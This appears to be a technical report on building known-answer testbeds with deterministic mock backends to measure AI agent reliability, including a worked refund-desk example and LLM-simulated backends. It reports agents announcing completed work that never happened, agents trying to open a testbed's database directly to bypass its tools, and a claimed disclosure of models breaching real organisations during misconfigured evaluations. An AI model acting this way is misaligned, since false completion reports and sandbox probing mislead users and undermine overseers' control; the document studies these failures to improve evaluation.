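# Known-answer testbeds with deterministic mock backends for measuring AI agent reliability

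## What a known-answer testbed is

A known-answer testbed is a small simulated world in which an AI agent attempts tasks whose correct results the designers fixed beforehand. For example, the agent may have to return an online order or cancel a flight. One program imitates the shop's or airline's services and stores the data. When the agent stops, another program checks the data and records a pass or a failure. Researchers can use these records to count how often an agent succeeds and measure how much its results vary between attempts. They can also compare the records with the signs people rely on outside the laboratory, especially the agent's own report that the job is done, to see whether those signs are trustworthy.

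An agent here is a language model running in a loop. The model receives a request and a list of tools. It then either writes a message or issues a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and its arguments. Software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the loop continues until the model stops. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report on testing agents, divides an agent into four parts: the prompt, the tools, the language model with its sampling settings, and the control logic that connects them. A success rate measures that whole combination, so the same model may score differently with a different prompt. The backend is the services and stored data that the tool calls read and change.

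In one task from τ-bench, a customer-service testbed by the company Sierra, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules permit only one return or one exchange per delivered order. If she has to choose, she wants whichever option saves her more, and she wants to hear both amounts. The only correct outcome is that the database shows a return request for the water bottle and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. According to *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a program compares the contents of the database at the end of the run (the terminal state) with the expected contents, then searches the messages for the two figures. The agent may look things up in any order and phrase its replies freely.

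The oracle is the program that decides whether a run passed. To get the expected final state, the designers store a reference solution, a sequence of calls known to solve the task, and run it on a fresh copy of the data. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a later work on extending such benchmarks, calls this design final-state evaluation and acknowledges that a single yes-or-no check on the final state ignores how efficiently the agent worked and how well it treated the customer.

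An agent's closing message, however confident, is not reliable evidence that it completed the task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked" when success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. The agent sees only its own calls and the replies to them, not the database itself. It writes the closing message from the same context in which it may have misread a rule or forgotten to issue the call that would have changed the database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that announced a $686 refund of which the database held no record, and it classes 616 of 1,730 failed customer-service runs as false successes of this sort. In *RUIBench* (2026), most failed runs of two coding agents that controlled robots also ended in a claim of completion.

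Ground truth is the true outcome of a run, established independently of what the agent says. An oracle is an attempt to compute that outcome, and it can be wrong. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines ground truth as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and adds that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. A testbed avoids most of this difficulty because it is nearly trivial by design. Its designers wrote the data, the rules and the request, so they can work out the acceptable result.

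They can still get the check wrong in two ways. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it passes is correct, and complete if it passes everything that is correct. Yao and colleagues admit that their oracle may not be sound. An agent that returns the water bottle without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's policy but still leaves the database in the correct state. Anthropic reports the opposite error. On a flight-booking task in τ²-bench (the successor to τ-bench), its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the oracle marked the attempt as a failure.

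### Stubs, mocks and live services

Programmers have long replaced parts of a system with stand-ins for testing. *Test Double Patterns* (Meszaros, 2007) describes several kinds, and its distinction between stubs and fake objects matters a great deal for agents. A stub returns values that the tester set in advance. A fake object is a lightweight working version of the real component that stores data, so a later call can retrieve what an earlier call saved.

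In one task from *ToolSandbox*, an Apple testbed (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), an agent has to send a text message from a phone whose cellular service is off. The first attempt fails with a connection error. The agent should infer the cause, switch the service on and try again. In a harder version, it must first turn off low-battery mode, which blocks the cellular setting. A stub cannot test this properly. If the tester scripts the replies as "error, then sent", an agent that just repeats the call will pass without having fixed anything. A stand-in with memory sends the message only if the agent has changed the setting. It also leaves a final state for the tester to inspect, whereas with a stub the tester can examine only the calls.

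Meszaros uses "mock object" only for a stand-in that verifies which calls arrive, while researchers who test agents tend to use "mock" for any simulated service, including what he would call a fake. In this report, a deterministic mock backend is a coded imitation of a backend that gives the same response and moves to the same new state whenever it receives the same call in the same state.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) models a service as a function that takes a request and the current state and returns a new state and an output. Three things can serve as that function when an agent makes a call.

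The backend can be the live service. The agent then encounters the service's real behaviour, including its quirks, but the data changes, so an answer that was correct yesterday may be wrong today. The agent's mistakes also have real effects. If it issues a refund in error, real money is paid out.

The backend can be a coded mock, which makes every run repeatable and open to inspection. But a mock has only the behavior its programmers thought to include, and Pysklo and colleagues remark that mocks can underspecify how real business software responds.

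The mock backend can also be a language model that reads a description of the tool and writes a plausible reply. Designers then don't have to code each service, and an agent can try tools that nobody has implemented, but the model's replies may contradict the stored data. *EnvSimBench* (2026) gives an example in which an agent tries to mark a to-do item as completed. The stored record, which was included in the model's prompt, showed the item as in progress, so the call should have succeeded. The model instead returned an error saying that the item was already completed, and predicted no change to the data. If a tester then compared terminal states, the result would reflect the simulator's error as well as the agent's performance.

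Testbeds do not always fit into one of these categories. Agent-Diff runs replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, built from the products' public specifications, so that agents send the same requests as they would to the originals. These replicas are still coded imitations, but far more effort went into making them faithful. ToolSandbox consists mostly of its own Python functions but also wraps a few tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace for outside web services. τ-bench combines a coded database with a language model that plays the customer.

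### A fixed world and a random agent

"Deterministic" describes the backend, not the agent. A language model normally samples each next piece of text from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same task can differ from the first sentence. In the survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) name this as a main difference from ordinary software testing, which assumes that the same input gives the same output. Programmers call a test "flaky" if it passes one day and fails the next with no change to the code, and they treat the flakiness as a defect to remove. Bhardwaj argues that for agents the variation is a property of the thing under test, which the tester should measure.

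Measuring an agent's reliability requires keeping everything else constant. Suppose an agent books a flight in the morning and fails to in the afternoon. On a live airline site, the seat may have sold out or the forms may have changed, and the two results alone can't distinguish those causes from a change in the agent's choices. A deterministic mock that starts both runs from an identical copy of the data, as Agent-Diff does, rules out those causes, so any difference comes from the agent. In τ-bench, a difference can also come from the simulated customer, because a sampled language model writes the customer's lines too. Its repeated runs therefore measure the agent together with a customer who words the same request differently each time.

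A deterministic mock computes each reply from the call and the current state, so it guarantees the same reply only when both are the same. Replies can differ between runs if the agent makes different calls. For example, an agent that searches for the wrong order gets that order's details, and this early mistake can affect the rest of the run.

In a fixed test environment, repeated runs can separate an agent's consistency from its average success rate. If one agent always solves the same seventy-five of a hundred tasks and never solves the rest, and another has an independent 75% chance of success on every attempt at every task, both will score about 75% on a single run through the list. When a task counts only if the agent solves it three times in a row, the first agent still scores 75%, but the second scores about 42% (0.75³). Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this kind, pass^k,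 which is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks.

The erratic agent is more useful when a person checks each result and can ask for another try, because three tries will produce at least one success on about 98% of tasks, while the steady agent stays at 75%. But the steady agent has an advantage in a service that deals with each customer once and unsupervised, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. Its average success rate doesn't show this advantage. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore treat reliability as a separate objective from task success, and divide it into consistency over repeated runs of the same task and robustness when the input varies or a tool breaks. A tester can measure consistency directly with a deterministic backend, but measuring robustness also requires deliberately changing the world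 and recording the change.

Outside the testbed there is usually no oracle, since a company that already had the expected terminal state for each customer's request would have little need for the agent. The company can observe the agent's claim of success, perhaps a stated confidence, or the verdict of a judge model, which is a second language model asked to grade the run. A reliability signal is anything like these that can be observed without the ground truth and is used to predict whether a run succeeded. Measuring a signal's accuracy requires a set of runs whose true outcomes are known independently of the signal, and a known-answer testbed supplies many such runs.

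In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write code to control a robot, each agent made 75 attempts. An agent could end an attempt by declaring success or failure, and an independent verifier determined the true result. One agent succeeded 55 times and claimed success in 54 of those attempts. It also claimed success in 3 of its 20 failures, so its claims of success were right 54 times out of 57, or about 95% of the time. A second agent succeeded 37 times and claimed success in 36 of those attempts, but it also claimed success in 13 of its 38 failures, so its claims were right only about 73% of the time. The two agents recognised their successes almost equally well, but the second agent's claims are much weaker evidence of success, partly because it overclaims more and partly because it fails more often. A third agent ended 18 of its 41 failed attempts without a verdict. The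 benchmark counts such cases separately because an attempt cut short by a limit doesn't show what the agent would have concluded.

### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "known answer" was used earlier in cryptography, where engineers check an encryption program by giving it an input whose correct output they already know. The American standards institute NIST included such tests in its validation procedure for the ciphers DES and Skipjack. The US federal standard for cryptographic modules, as quoted in Mozilla's *VE 09*, requires a module to run them at power-up and to fail if the calculated output differs from the known answer. One comparison per input is enough for a cipher because it is deterministic, but the same comparison on an agent gives only one sample from a distribution of results. NIST also cautions that matching its published test values for AES, a later cipher, is an informal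 check that does not replace formal validation, and this caution applies more directly to agents.

The stand-ins and the oracle come from software testing. Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978 and describe automating oracles as the neglected half of the field, since a machine that generates thousands of test inputs is of limited use if a person must judge every output. Meszaros warned that a test with a stand-in runs the system in a configuration that will never be used in production, and advised keeping at least one test without one.

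In 2024 several groups combined these elements to test language-model agents that change stored data. τ-bench had 115 retail and 50 airline tasks and compared the final database with a single goal state. AppWorld, as *ProST* (2025) describes it, simulated nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify, and had 750 tasks that agents solved by writing code. Its oracle ran hand-written assertions against the final database, so more than one final state could pass. ToolSandbox, with 1,032 test cases, also checked what happened during the run. It used milestones, which are events that must happen in a permitted order, and minefields, which are events that must not happen. For example, an agent scored zero if it made up the current time because no tool could supply it.

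In 2024, GPT-4o, then among the best models available, solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks and 35% of its airline tasks on average, and had about a 25% chance of solving the same retail task eight times in a row. Testbed designs have changed less since then than the scores have. *T1-Bench* (2026) also grounds its conversations in deterministic data and executable tools, and the testbed in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) still requires an exact match of the final database, now across ten domains. Agents now pass more often. In the τ²-bench runs that Advani collected from eight more recent model families, 8,146 of 9,876 succeeded. The tasks differ from those used in 2024, so the two sets of figures do not measure progress exactly, but anyone studying failures on such a testbed must now run many trials that succeed to collect the ones that fail.

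## How to build a simulated backend with known answers

Suppose an agent at a shop's refund desk receives this message: "This is Dana Reyes. The lamp that arrived yesterday is broken. Please refund it. My card or store credit, I don't mind which." The correct outcome is a single $48 refund for one particular lamp. A backend that lets a program check that outcome needs only three orders and a few short functions. Building it takes the same steps as building the much larger backends that researchers have published.

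### The starting data

The designer first writes down everything that exists before the agent starts. The refund desk has an empty table of refunds and this table of orders:

| Order | Customer | Item | Price | Delivered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-101 | Dana Reyes | Desk lamp | $48 | 10 Feb 2026 | delivered |
| O-102 | Dana Reyes | Desk lamp | $48 | 3 Mar 2026 | delivered |
| O-103 | Ben Okafor | Kettle | $35 | 3 Mar 2026 | delivered |

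Three rows are enough for an agent to make mistakes. Dana has two identical lamps at the same price, so an agent that takes the first lamp it finds will refund the wrong one. The kettle belongs to another customer, and nothing in the task should change it.

Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built imitations of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack for 44 office tasks in *CLAWSBENCH*. They call the records that a task depends on "needles" and the surrounding records "fillers". In Dana's case, the needle is O-102, and the agent has to find it because Dana gives no order number. Agents face the same problem in 147 of the 224 tasks in Agent-Diff.

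Published simulated backends can be small. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft testbed with 507 tasks in five business domains. Its retail domain has 86 rows in 22 tables, and its largest domain, an IT and HR desk at a consulting firm, has 231 rows in 30 tables. The agent must follow a policy document of 945 to 3,684 words, and the average task takes 4.4 to 8.8 actions, depending on the domain.

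Designers can also start from the tools and work back to the data. For Agent-Diff, Pysklo and colleagues drew a random list of operations for each task and asked language models to write a request that required those operations, along with checks on the result and, in most cases, the starting records. Human reviewers then discarded tasks that could not run, made some requests vaguer and added decoy records. This method produces tasks quickly, but the same model may write both the question and its answer, so the method relies heavily on the reviewers.

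### Tools as functions of state and arguments

The refund desk offers the agent two tools. One reads the data and the other changes it:

```
NOW = 4 March 2026, 10:00

list_orders(state, customer):
    rows = all orders in state with this customer
    return rows sorted by order number

refund(state, order_id, amount, method, note):
    order = state.orders[order_id]
    if there is no such order:            return error
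    if amount is not between 0 and price: return error
    if method is not card or credit:      return error
    if NOW - order.delivered > 30 days:   return error
    id = "R-" + (number of rows in state.refunds + 1)
    add row (id, order_id, amount, method, note, NOW)
        to state.refunds
    order.status = "refunded"
    return id
```

`state` holds the current contents of the tables. This backend is deterministic because its functions use no random numbers and call no outside service.

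The designer has to decide which rules the tools enforce. This `refund` function rejects late refunds, so no agent can issue one. If the designer removed the check and stated the 30-day limit only in the agent's instructions, an agent that ignored the limit would change the data, and the oracle could record the violation. The best guide is the real service. If the shop's software blocks late refunds, the mock should too.

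The agent doesn't see this code, only a written description of each tool, and that description can greatly affect its score. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, built 12 simulated servers with 42 tools for work such as billing, chat, inventory and calendars. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of offering tools to agents.) In one experiment, agents wrote short scripts that called the tools, and Rai compared descriptions with and without notes on what each tool returns, keeping the servers and data the same. Without the notes, one model's success rate fell from 89% to 66% and another's from about 56% to 16%, while a third stayed near 98%. Tool descriptions are therefore part of the fixed world, and if a tester rewrites them between two sets of runs, the results are no longer comparable.

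### A fixed clock, fixed identifiers and a fixed order

Dana says that the lamp arrived "yesterday", and the shop accepts refunds for 30 days. Both facts depend on the current date, so the backend uses its own clock, fixed at 10:00 on 4 March 2026. If it used the computer's real clock, "yesterday" would be wrong from 5 March, because the lamp arrived on 3 March. From 3 April, the tool would reject even the correct refund.

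The agent needs the same date as the backend. A language model has no clock, so the surrounding software usually puts the date in the prompt. If that software supplies the real date, the agent will look for a lamp delivery on a day when the simulated shop had no deliveries.

A frozen clock gives every new record the same timestamp, so a tool that sorts records by time cannot order them reliably. The designer can instead advance the clock by one second per call. The time is still part of the state, but a correct refund will have a timestamp one second later if the agent looks up an extra order before issuing it.

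New records also need predictable identifiers. Many services generate them at random or from the time. The ULID, a common format, starts with the machine's clock time in milliseconds, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) explains in *NovaFabric*, a paper on recording agent runs. With such identifiers, two correct runs would leave different databases, and an exact comparison would fail at least one of them. The refund desk instead numbers its refunds from the rows already in the table, so the first refund is always R-1, and emptying the table restarts the numbering. If the program kept the count outside the stored data and nobody reset it between runs, the first run would create R-1 and the second R-2.

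The order of search results is easier to overlook. SQL databases may return rows in any order unless the query specifies one. Suppose a careless agent always refunds the first lamp in the list. If the database returns O-102 first on Monday and O-101 first on Tuesday, the agent passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday, though its behavior hasn't changed. Sorting the results makes the outcome repeatable, but this agent would always fail if they were sorted by order number and always pass if they were sorted newest first. A careful designer might include both versions of the task, because the tester can't tell from either one alone whether the agent reads the delivery dates.

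To find leftover randomness, the designer can run the same calls twice from the same starting data and compare every reply and table. Rai confirmed that each task in the test set was deterministic without looking at any agent's results.

### Snapshot and restore

A snapshot is a stored copy of the starting data, and every run should begin from a fresh copy. Suppose the first agent refunds the lamp correctly and nobody resets the tables. The second agent finds O-102 already marked as refunded, tells Dana so and stops. That is the right decision given the data it saw, but an oracle that checks for a new refund will mark the run as failed.

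For a small world, copying the tables in memory is enough. ClawsBench keeps each service in its own SQLite database, saves a snapshot before each task and runs every service as a separate process. Agent-Diff uses one PostgreSQL database but creates a separate area for each run, fills it from a template and deletes it afterwards. ThinkingBox starts new server processes for every attempt, loads the initial records into them and shuts them down at the end, even if the run crashes.

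Separate copies also let testers run attempts at the same time, which matters when they repeat each task 20 times, as they do with ThinkingBox. If two simultaneous attempts shared a table, refunds from one could appear in the other. In the ThinkingBox paper, Li and colleagues warn that success rates over repeated attempts would be unreliable if the attempts shared database rows, cached tool results or side effects.

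### A reference solution

The reference solution for Dana's lamp needs only one call:

```
accepted = []
for method in [card, credit]:
    state = copy of snapshot
    refund(state, "O-102", 48, method, note = "")
    add diff(snapshot, state) to accepted
```

The loop runs twice, once for each acceptable end state, because Dana will accept either form of payment. `diff` lists the changes between two copies of the data. Running the tools to calculate the expected result is safer than typing it by hand, because the designer might forget that `refund` also changes the order's status.

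If the reference solution produces an error, the task is broken, and the designer learns this before any agent attempts it. Rai kept only tasks that a reference solver could complete. The solver also made new tasks easy to generate. Each task comes from a template, and changing the random seed fills in different records, from which the solver computes the new answer. However, the 119 tasks in Rai's main test come from only 21 templates, so many are variations on each other.

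A reference solution also helps interpret failures. In ClawsBench, agents never solved two of the 44 tasks under any of the 33 combinations of model, agent software and instructions. Both tasks have stored solutions, which shows that a solution exists but doesn't prove that the instructions lead to it, and one task has "ambiguous" in its name. For ThinkingBox, Li and colleagues therefore also removed tasks with unclear goals and tasks whose checks depended on the particular calls an agent made.

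### Comparing the end states

After a correct run with payment to the card, O-102 has a new status and the refunds table has one row:

| Order | Customer | Item | Price | Delivered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-101 | Dana Reyes | Desk lamp | $48 | 10 Feb 2026 | delivered |
| O-102 | Dana Reyes | Desk lamp | $48 | 3 Mar 2026 | **refunded** |
| O-103 | Ben Okafor | Kettle | $35 | 3 Mar 2026 | delivered |

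| Refund | Order | Amount | Method | Note | Created |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-1 | O-102 | $48 | card | (any text) | 4 Mar 2026, 10:00 |

The oracle compares the tables before and after the run and looks for the resulting list of changes among the accepted ones:

```
IGNORED = [refunds.note]

diff(before, after):
    changes = []
    for every row in either copy:
        old = the row in before, without IGNORED fields
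        new = the row in after, without IGNORED fields
        if old and new differ: add (row id, old, new)
    return changes

oracle(before, after, accepted):
    return PASS if diff(before, after) is in accepted
    otherwise return FAIL
```

The oracle ignores the note because agents may word the same reason differently, such as "arrived broken" and "damaged in transit". This means it will also pass an offensive or false note. If the reason matters to the shop, the designer can replace the free text with a short list of codes and compare those.

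Any change outside the accepted lists fails the run, even one the designer never thought of, such as a change to Ben's kettle. There is no separate list of forbidden side effects.

Here are the verdicts on five possible runs. Two columns show what simpler checks would have found.

| Run | Change to the data | Closing message | Refunds total $48? | O-102 marked refunded? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
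| A. Correct | One $48 refund for O-102 | "Your refund is done" | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| B. No action | None | Asks Dana to phone the shop | No | No | Fail |
| C. Claim without action | None | "Your refund is done" | No | No | Fail |
| D. Wrong order | One $48 refund for O-101 | "Your refund is done" | Yes | No | Fail |
| E. Refund issued twice | Two $48 refunds for O-102 | "Your refund is done" | No | Yes | Fail |

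A check on the total amount would pass run D, and a check on the order's status would pass run E. Only the full comparison passes run A and fails the rest. Runs B and C leave identical data, so the oracle can't distinguish them. To count false successes, the tester has to store the closing message with the verdict. Runs C, D and E are false successes, and run B is an honest failure.

None of these five runs requires a language model, so the designer can script them all and confirm that the oracle's verdicts are correct before paying for any model calls.

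The published systems make this comparison in different ways. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent says it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty, as in run C. The test computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the data) for both the actual and the expected database, and requires the two to match. This single comparison covers every row, but a mismatch doesn't show which data differ, and one stray timestamp is enough to cause one.

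Microsoft also shows a looser test that checks only named fields: the booking must contain the request, and the support ticket must be marked as solved. These conditions are easy to read and don't depend on the steps the agent took. But on their own, they would pass an agent that added the request and then cancelled somebody else's booking. Microsoft warns against a third kind of test, which requires calls in a fixed order, because it fails an agent that reads the ticket before the booking or retries after a temporary error.

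Agent-Diff checks both the changes a task requires and any other changes the agent makes. It sorts the changes into added, deleted and modified rows. The designer then writes conditions, for example that the deleted rows must include exactly one file with a certain name. Every remaining change must involve only fields on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update. Any other change, such as deleting an unrelated file, reduces the task's score to zero, even if the agent meets eight of ten conditions.

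Some requirements can't be checked from the data. For example, the hotel's agent should tell the guest that a quiet room depends on availability, and it can word this in many ways. In such cases, ThinkingBox uses a judge model to answer a narrow yes-or-no question. It needs this for only 30 of its 507 tasks and grades the other 477 solely on backend state and side effects.

A pass/fail score also doesn't show how much harm a failure did. Run B costs the shop nothing, but run E costs it $48. ClawsBench scores 24 of its tasks from −1 to 1, giving 0 to an agent that does nothing and a negative score to one that causes irreversible harm. On such a scale, E would rank below B. C would still tie with B because the score depends only on the data, even though Dana is now waiting for money that won't arrive.

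### Matching the real service

Run E is possible only because the `refund` function compares each refund with the price and ignores earlier refunds. If the shop's real software rejects a second refund, the mock should reject it too. The agent's repeated call would then produce a harmless error, and the run would pass. So the same behavior can pass or fail depending on how closely the mock matches the real software.

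Li and colleagues checked the ClawsBench mocks against the real services. They sent requests to real accounts and stored 169 pairs of requests and replies. They then sent the same requests to the mocks and compared field names, value types and the resulting changes to the data. A set of 328 automated tests repeats these comparisons. They found 11 recurring classes of bugs, which they fixed before the evaluation, and documented 65 quirks of the real interfaces.

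Eight of the 11 classes concern the shape of a reply:

- After a change, the mock returned the whole record, while the real service returned only a few fields. This was the most frequent class.
- The mock returned an empty value for a field that the real service leaves out.
- The fields in a reply depended on the format that the caller requested.
- An empty search result had a different structure.
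- The mock included fields with default values that the real service omits.
- Lists contained as much detail as individual records.
- Subtypes of a record, such as system labels and user labels in Gmail, needed different fields.
- The mock flattened nested data or left out its inner fields.

These bugs can make a task easier or harder without changing its answer. For example, if the real `refund` function returns only "R-1" but the mock returns the complete order with its new status, the agent sees confirmation that it would have to look up in the real shop.

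The remaining three classes affect the simulated world. Records that always exist in a real account were missing from the starting data, values that the real service recalculates were fixed in the mock, and some operations changed the data differently from the real service. The last class is the most serious for a known-answer test. If the mock's `refund` function changes the wrong data, the reference solution has the same error, and the oracle will compare every agent's result with a wrong answer.

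The tests cover only part of each service. The Gmail mock implements 62 of 67 methods, but the team recorded only 33 pairs for Gmail, so at least 29 of the implemented methods had no real reply to compare with. The team recorded or refreshed all the pairs within two weeks of the evaluation, but real services change, so anyone who reuses the mocks much later would have to record the pairs again.

For Agent-Diff, Pysklo and colleagues aim to match the real services only on the requests that the tasks require. This saves a lot of work, and they too test their replicas against the real services. But an agent may try an unexpected but legitimate approach, and if the replica doesn't support it, the agent may fail a task it could have completed on the real service.

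### Keeping the agent away from the answers and from live services

An agent with access to the stored data could bypass the tools. At the refund desk, it could write a row straight into the refunds table, and the oracle would score the result as perfect. In ClawsBench, where agents work through a command line, some searched for the database and tried to open it directly. File permissions stopped them, and they went back to the proper interface and mostly completed their tasks. ClawsBench reports no successful bypass in 7,224 trials. ThinkingBox loads the starting records and collects the results with tools hidden from the agent, which can call only the tools on its own list.

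The testbed also has to prevent calls from reaching real services. The refund desk is safe because its two functions only edit tables in memory. The danger is greater when agents write and run code. In Agent-Diff, the software around the agent intercepts each request to the real Slack and sends it to the local replica. If it missed a request and the test machine held a working password, the message would go to real people. It is safer to block all outside connections by default and to give the test machine only credentials that don't work anywhere else.

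A test that uses stored replies can seem isolated while still reaching live systems. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric records an agent's run and can later repeat it using the language model's stored replies. In all ten test scenarios, this replay made no calls to a live model. But NovaFabric had replaced only the model, so the repeated run still sent its tool calls to the live environment. Only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion, which Seyedkazemi Ardebili attributes to the missing tool replies. NovaFabric places separate controls on calls that change data. A homemade replay script without such controls would issue a second, real refund for Dana's lamp. One NovaFabric mode guarantees no outside calls, because it executes nothing and only displays the record.

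According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

### What it costs to build

The refund desk takes about forty lines of code, which a programmer could write and test in an afternoon. AppWorld is far larger. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, cite its reported size as about 60,000 lines of code for the simulation and 40,000 for the benchmark, plus some 1,800 unit tests, over 14 months of work. They say this amount of work is why their own team at PayPal let a language model play the backend instead.

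AppWorld's simulation needed about 130 lines of code for each of its 457 tools, roughly ten times as many per tool as the refund desk. Part of the difference probably comes from the way tools interact. In a larger shop, a refund might also have to update the stock, the customer's balance and a support ticket, and each connection needs code and tests. AppWorld's figures date from 2024, and coding agents should have made such code faster to write since then, though Chuang and colleagues don't estimate by how much. People still have to decide what counts as a correct result.

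Most teams don't need a testbed as large as AppWorld. Rai, an independent researcher and sole author, used a world of 42 tools. The easiest way to limit the work is to build only the tools that the tasks require and perhaps a few plausible alternatives. Even ClawsBench, which was designed for high fidelity, implements only 45 of the 83 methods in Slack's interface.

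## When a language model plays the backend or the user

Building only the tools that the tasks require is still a lot of work when the tasks require hundreds of them. Dialpad, a business communications company, wanted to test agents on customer-support work involving 281 tools from its production catalogue. At AppWorld's rate of about 130 lines per tool, coded imitations would have taken about 36,000 lines. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, explain that live tools weren't suitable either, because they limit how often a tester can call them, often have no separate test version, and could change real customers' data. They had a language model write the tools' replies instead.

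Chuang and colleagues at PayPal, who made the same choice, add that a coded backend needs new tables, functions and checks every time a product changes, which slows their work.

### Inferring the final state

Their method, Proxy State-Based Evaluation, still grades a run by its final state, but there is no database. The designers write a scenario that lists what the customer wants and knows, which records exist at the start, what they should look like at the end, and how the agent should behave. For Dana's lamp, the scenario would list both of her lamps and require a single refund for O-102. A run then goes as follows:

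1. A model playing the customer writes a message.
2. The agent sends a request in ordinary language to one of two simulated services, one for accounts and one for shopping.
3. Another model writes the service's reply. It works from the starting records and the current "proxy state", an estimate of what a real database would contain at that point.
4. A third model, the state tracker, reads the whole conversation so far and writes a new proxy state. It should change a record only if the service's reply reports a successful change.
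5. At the end, a judge model compares the final proxy state and the agent's messages with the scenario. It decides whether the agent succeeded and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated customer was at fault. A second judge looks for facts that the simulators made up.

The tracker rereads everything each time so that its early mistakes don't accumulate. But the simulated services also use the proxy state, so a mistake in it can still reach the agent as a wrong reply. When Chuang and colleagues used a weaker model, GPT-4o, as the tracker, the rate of made-up information in tool replies rose from 1.3% to 3.6%.

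The agents attempted each of 51 scenarios ten times, and the comparison was repeated with different models in the supporting roles. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each agent completed the task.

| Agent | GPT-5 simulates and judges | GPT-5 simulates, Gemini 2.5 Pro judges | Gemini 2.5 Pro simulates and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 85.8 | 75.8 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, after extra training | 77.3 | 71.9 | 80.0 |
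| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.7 | 62.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.6 | 53.8 | 64.6 |

The agents rank in the same order in all three columns. There is no sign that Gemini favors itself, since GPT-5's lead over it grows from 10 to 16 points when Gemini plays all the supporting roles. The scores are much less stable than the ranking. Changing the judge lowered them by 5 to 12 points, and the benefit of the extra training ranges from 12 to 18 points. A company that required 80% success before deployment would accept the best agent in two of the columns and reject it in the third.

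Chuang and colleagues report that their judges agree with human experts more than 90% of the time, which is probably an average over three questions. Two experts and the judge all agreed on whether the agent completed the task, which determines the score, in 82.7% of the sampled conversations. They all agreed on whether the simulated services or the simulated customer made things up in 94.7%. This measure is strict, because a disagreement between the two experts also counts against the judge, but 82.7% is the relevant figure for anyone using the success rates.

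When the scenarios were complete, the rate of made-up information was 1.33% for the simulated services and 0.67% for the simulated customer. Both rates rose as the team deleted facts. So the method saves the work of coding the tools but still requires careful work on each scenario. People who checked 50 of the tracker's intermediate states judged 92% correct.

### Predicting what a program would do

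The 92% figure measures how well the tracker's states fit the conversation. No program ran behind the conversation, so nobody could check whether real account software would have ended up in the same state. *EnvSimBench* does make this kind of comparison, using 400 tool calls from 167 small coded environments. For each call, a model receives the current data and the tool's source code, and has to predict the reply and every change to the data. Running the code gives the correct answer.

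Seven models predicted the state after a call almost perfectly when the call changed nothing, but they were correct only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed the data. With one change, the models scored between 36% and 72%, and with five changes, none scored above 4%.

The models often predicted replies much better than they predicted states. On calls with five changes, GLM-5 gave the exact reply 90% of the time and the correct state 2% of the time. This kind of error is hard for an agent to notice. Suppose a model plays Dana's refund desk and answers "R-1", as the real code would, but doesn't mark O-102 as refunded. A careful agent that looks up the order to confirm the refund will find it still marked "delivered" and may issue a second refund. *EnvSimBench* lists missing side effects like this one among the common errors.

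The models would do better in many testbeds than these scores suggest. A single wrong field counts as a failure, and some calls store the current time, which no model could predict, though a designer could avoid this by setting the clock to a fixed time. The models also ran with their reasoning modes off in the main comparison. The number of changes a call makes is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since most models correctly predicted the result of a call that blocked ten consecutive calendar dates. The 92% from PayPal is compatible with these results, because its sample came from all kinds of tool calls, presumably including many that only read data. But a tester who uses a model as the backend should expect the most errors on calls that change several records at once, which are often the ones that matter most.

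### Simulators for training

An imperfect simulator may still be good enough for training. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model with only 8 billion parameters invents the tasks, plays the customer and the tools, and grades the result. The argument is that an agent learning to use a weather service has to pick the right tool, pass the right city and date, and read the reply correctly, and that it doesn't matter much whether the reported weather is real.

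A stronger model rated 100 of these simulated runs on a scale from 1 to 5. The simulated customer scored 4.64, the simulated tools 3.77, the final grades 3.90 and overall fidelity 3.88. These ratings are hard to interpret because one model produced them by judging another's output. The results after training are better evidence. An agent trained this way improved from 43.0% to 45.6% on τ²-bench's retail tasks and from 15.8% to 17.5% on its telecom tasks. These gains are small, about three more retail tasks and two more telecom tasks out of 114 in each domain. But Tang and colleagues measured them on a testbed with a coded backend, so errors in the simulator could affect what the agent learned but not how it was scored.

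Laskar and colleagues use their simulated tools for the measurement itself. The model that plays a tool receives the tool's specification, the agent's arguments, the scenario and the conversation so far, and it can also simulate failures. Because there is no final database to compare with an expected one, a program can check only whether the agent called the required tools, recovered from any calls to unavailable tools and reached the end of the conversation. One small model, Ministral-8B, passed this check in 86.8% of 500 scenarios, but five judge models gave it a pass in only 10.8% on average.

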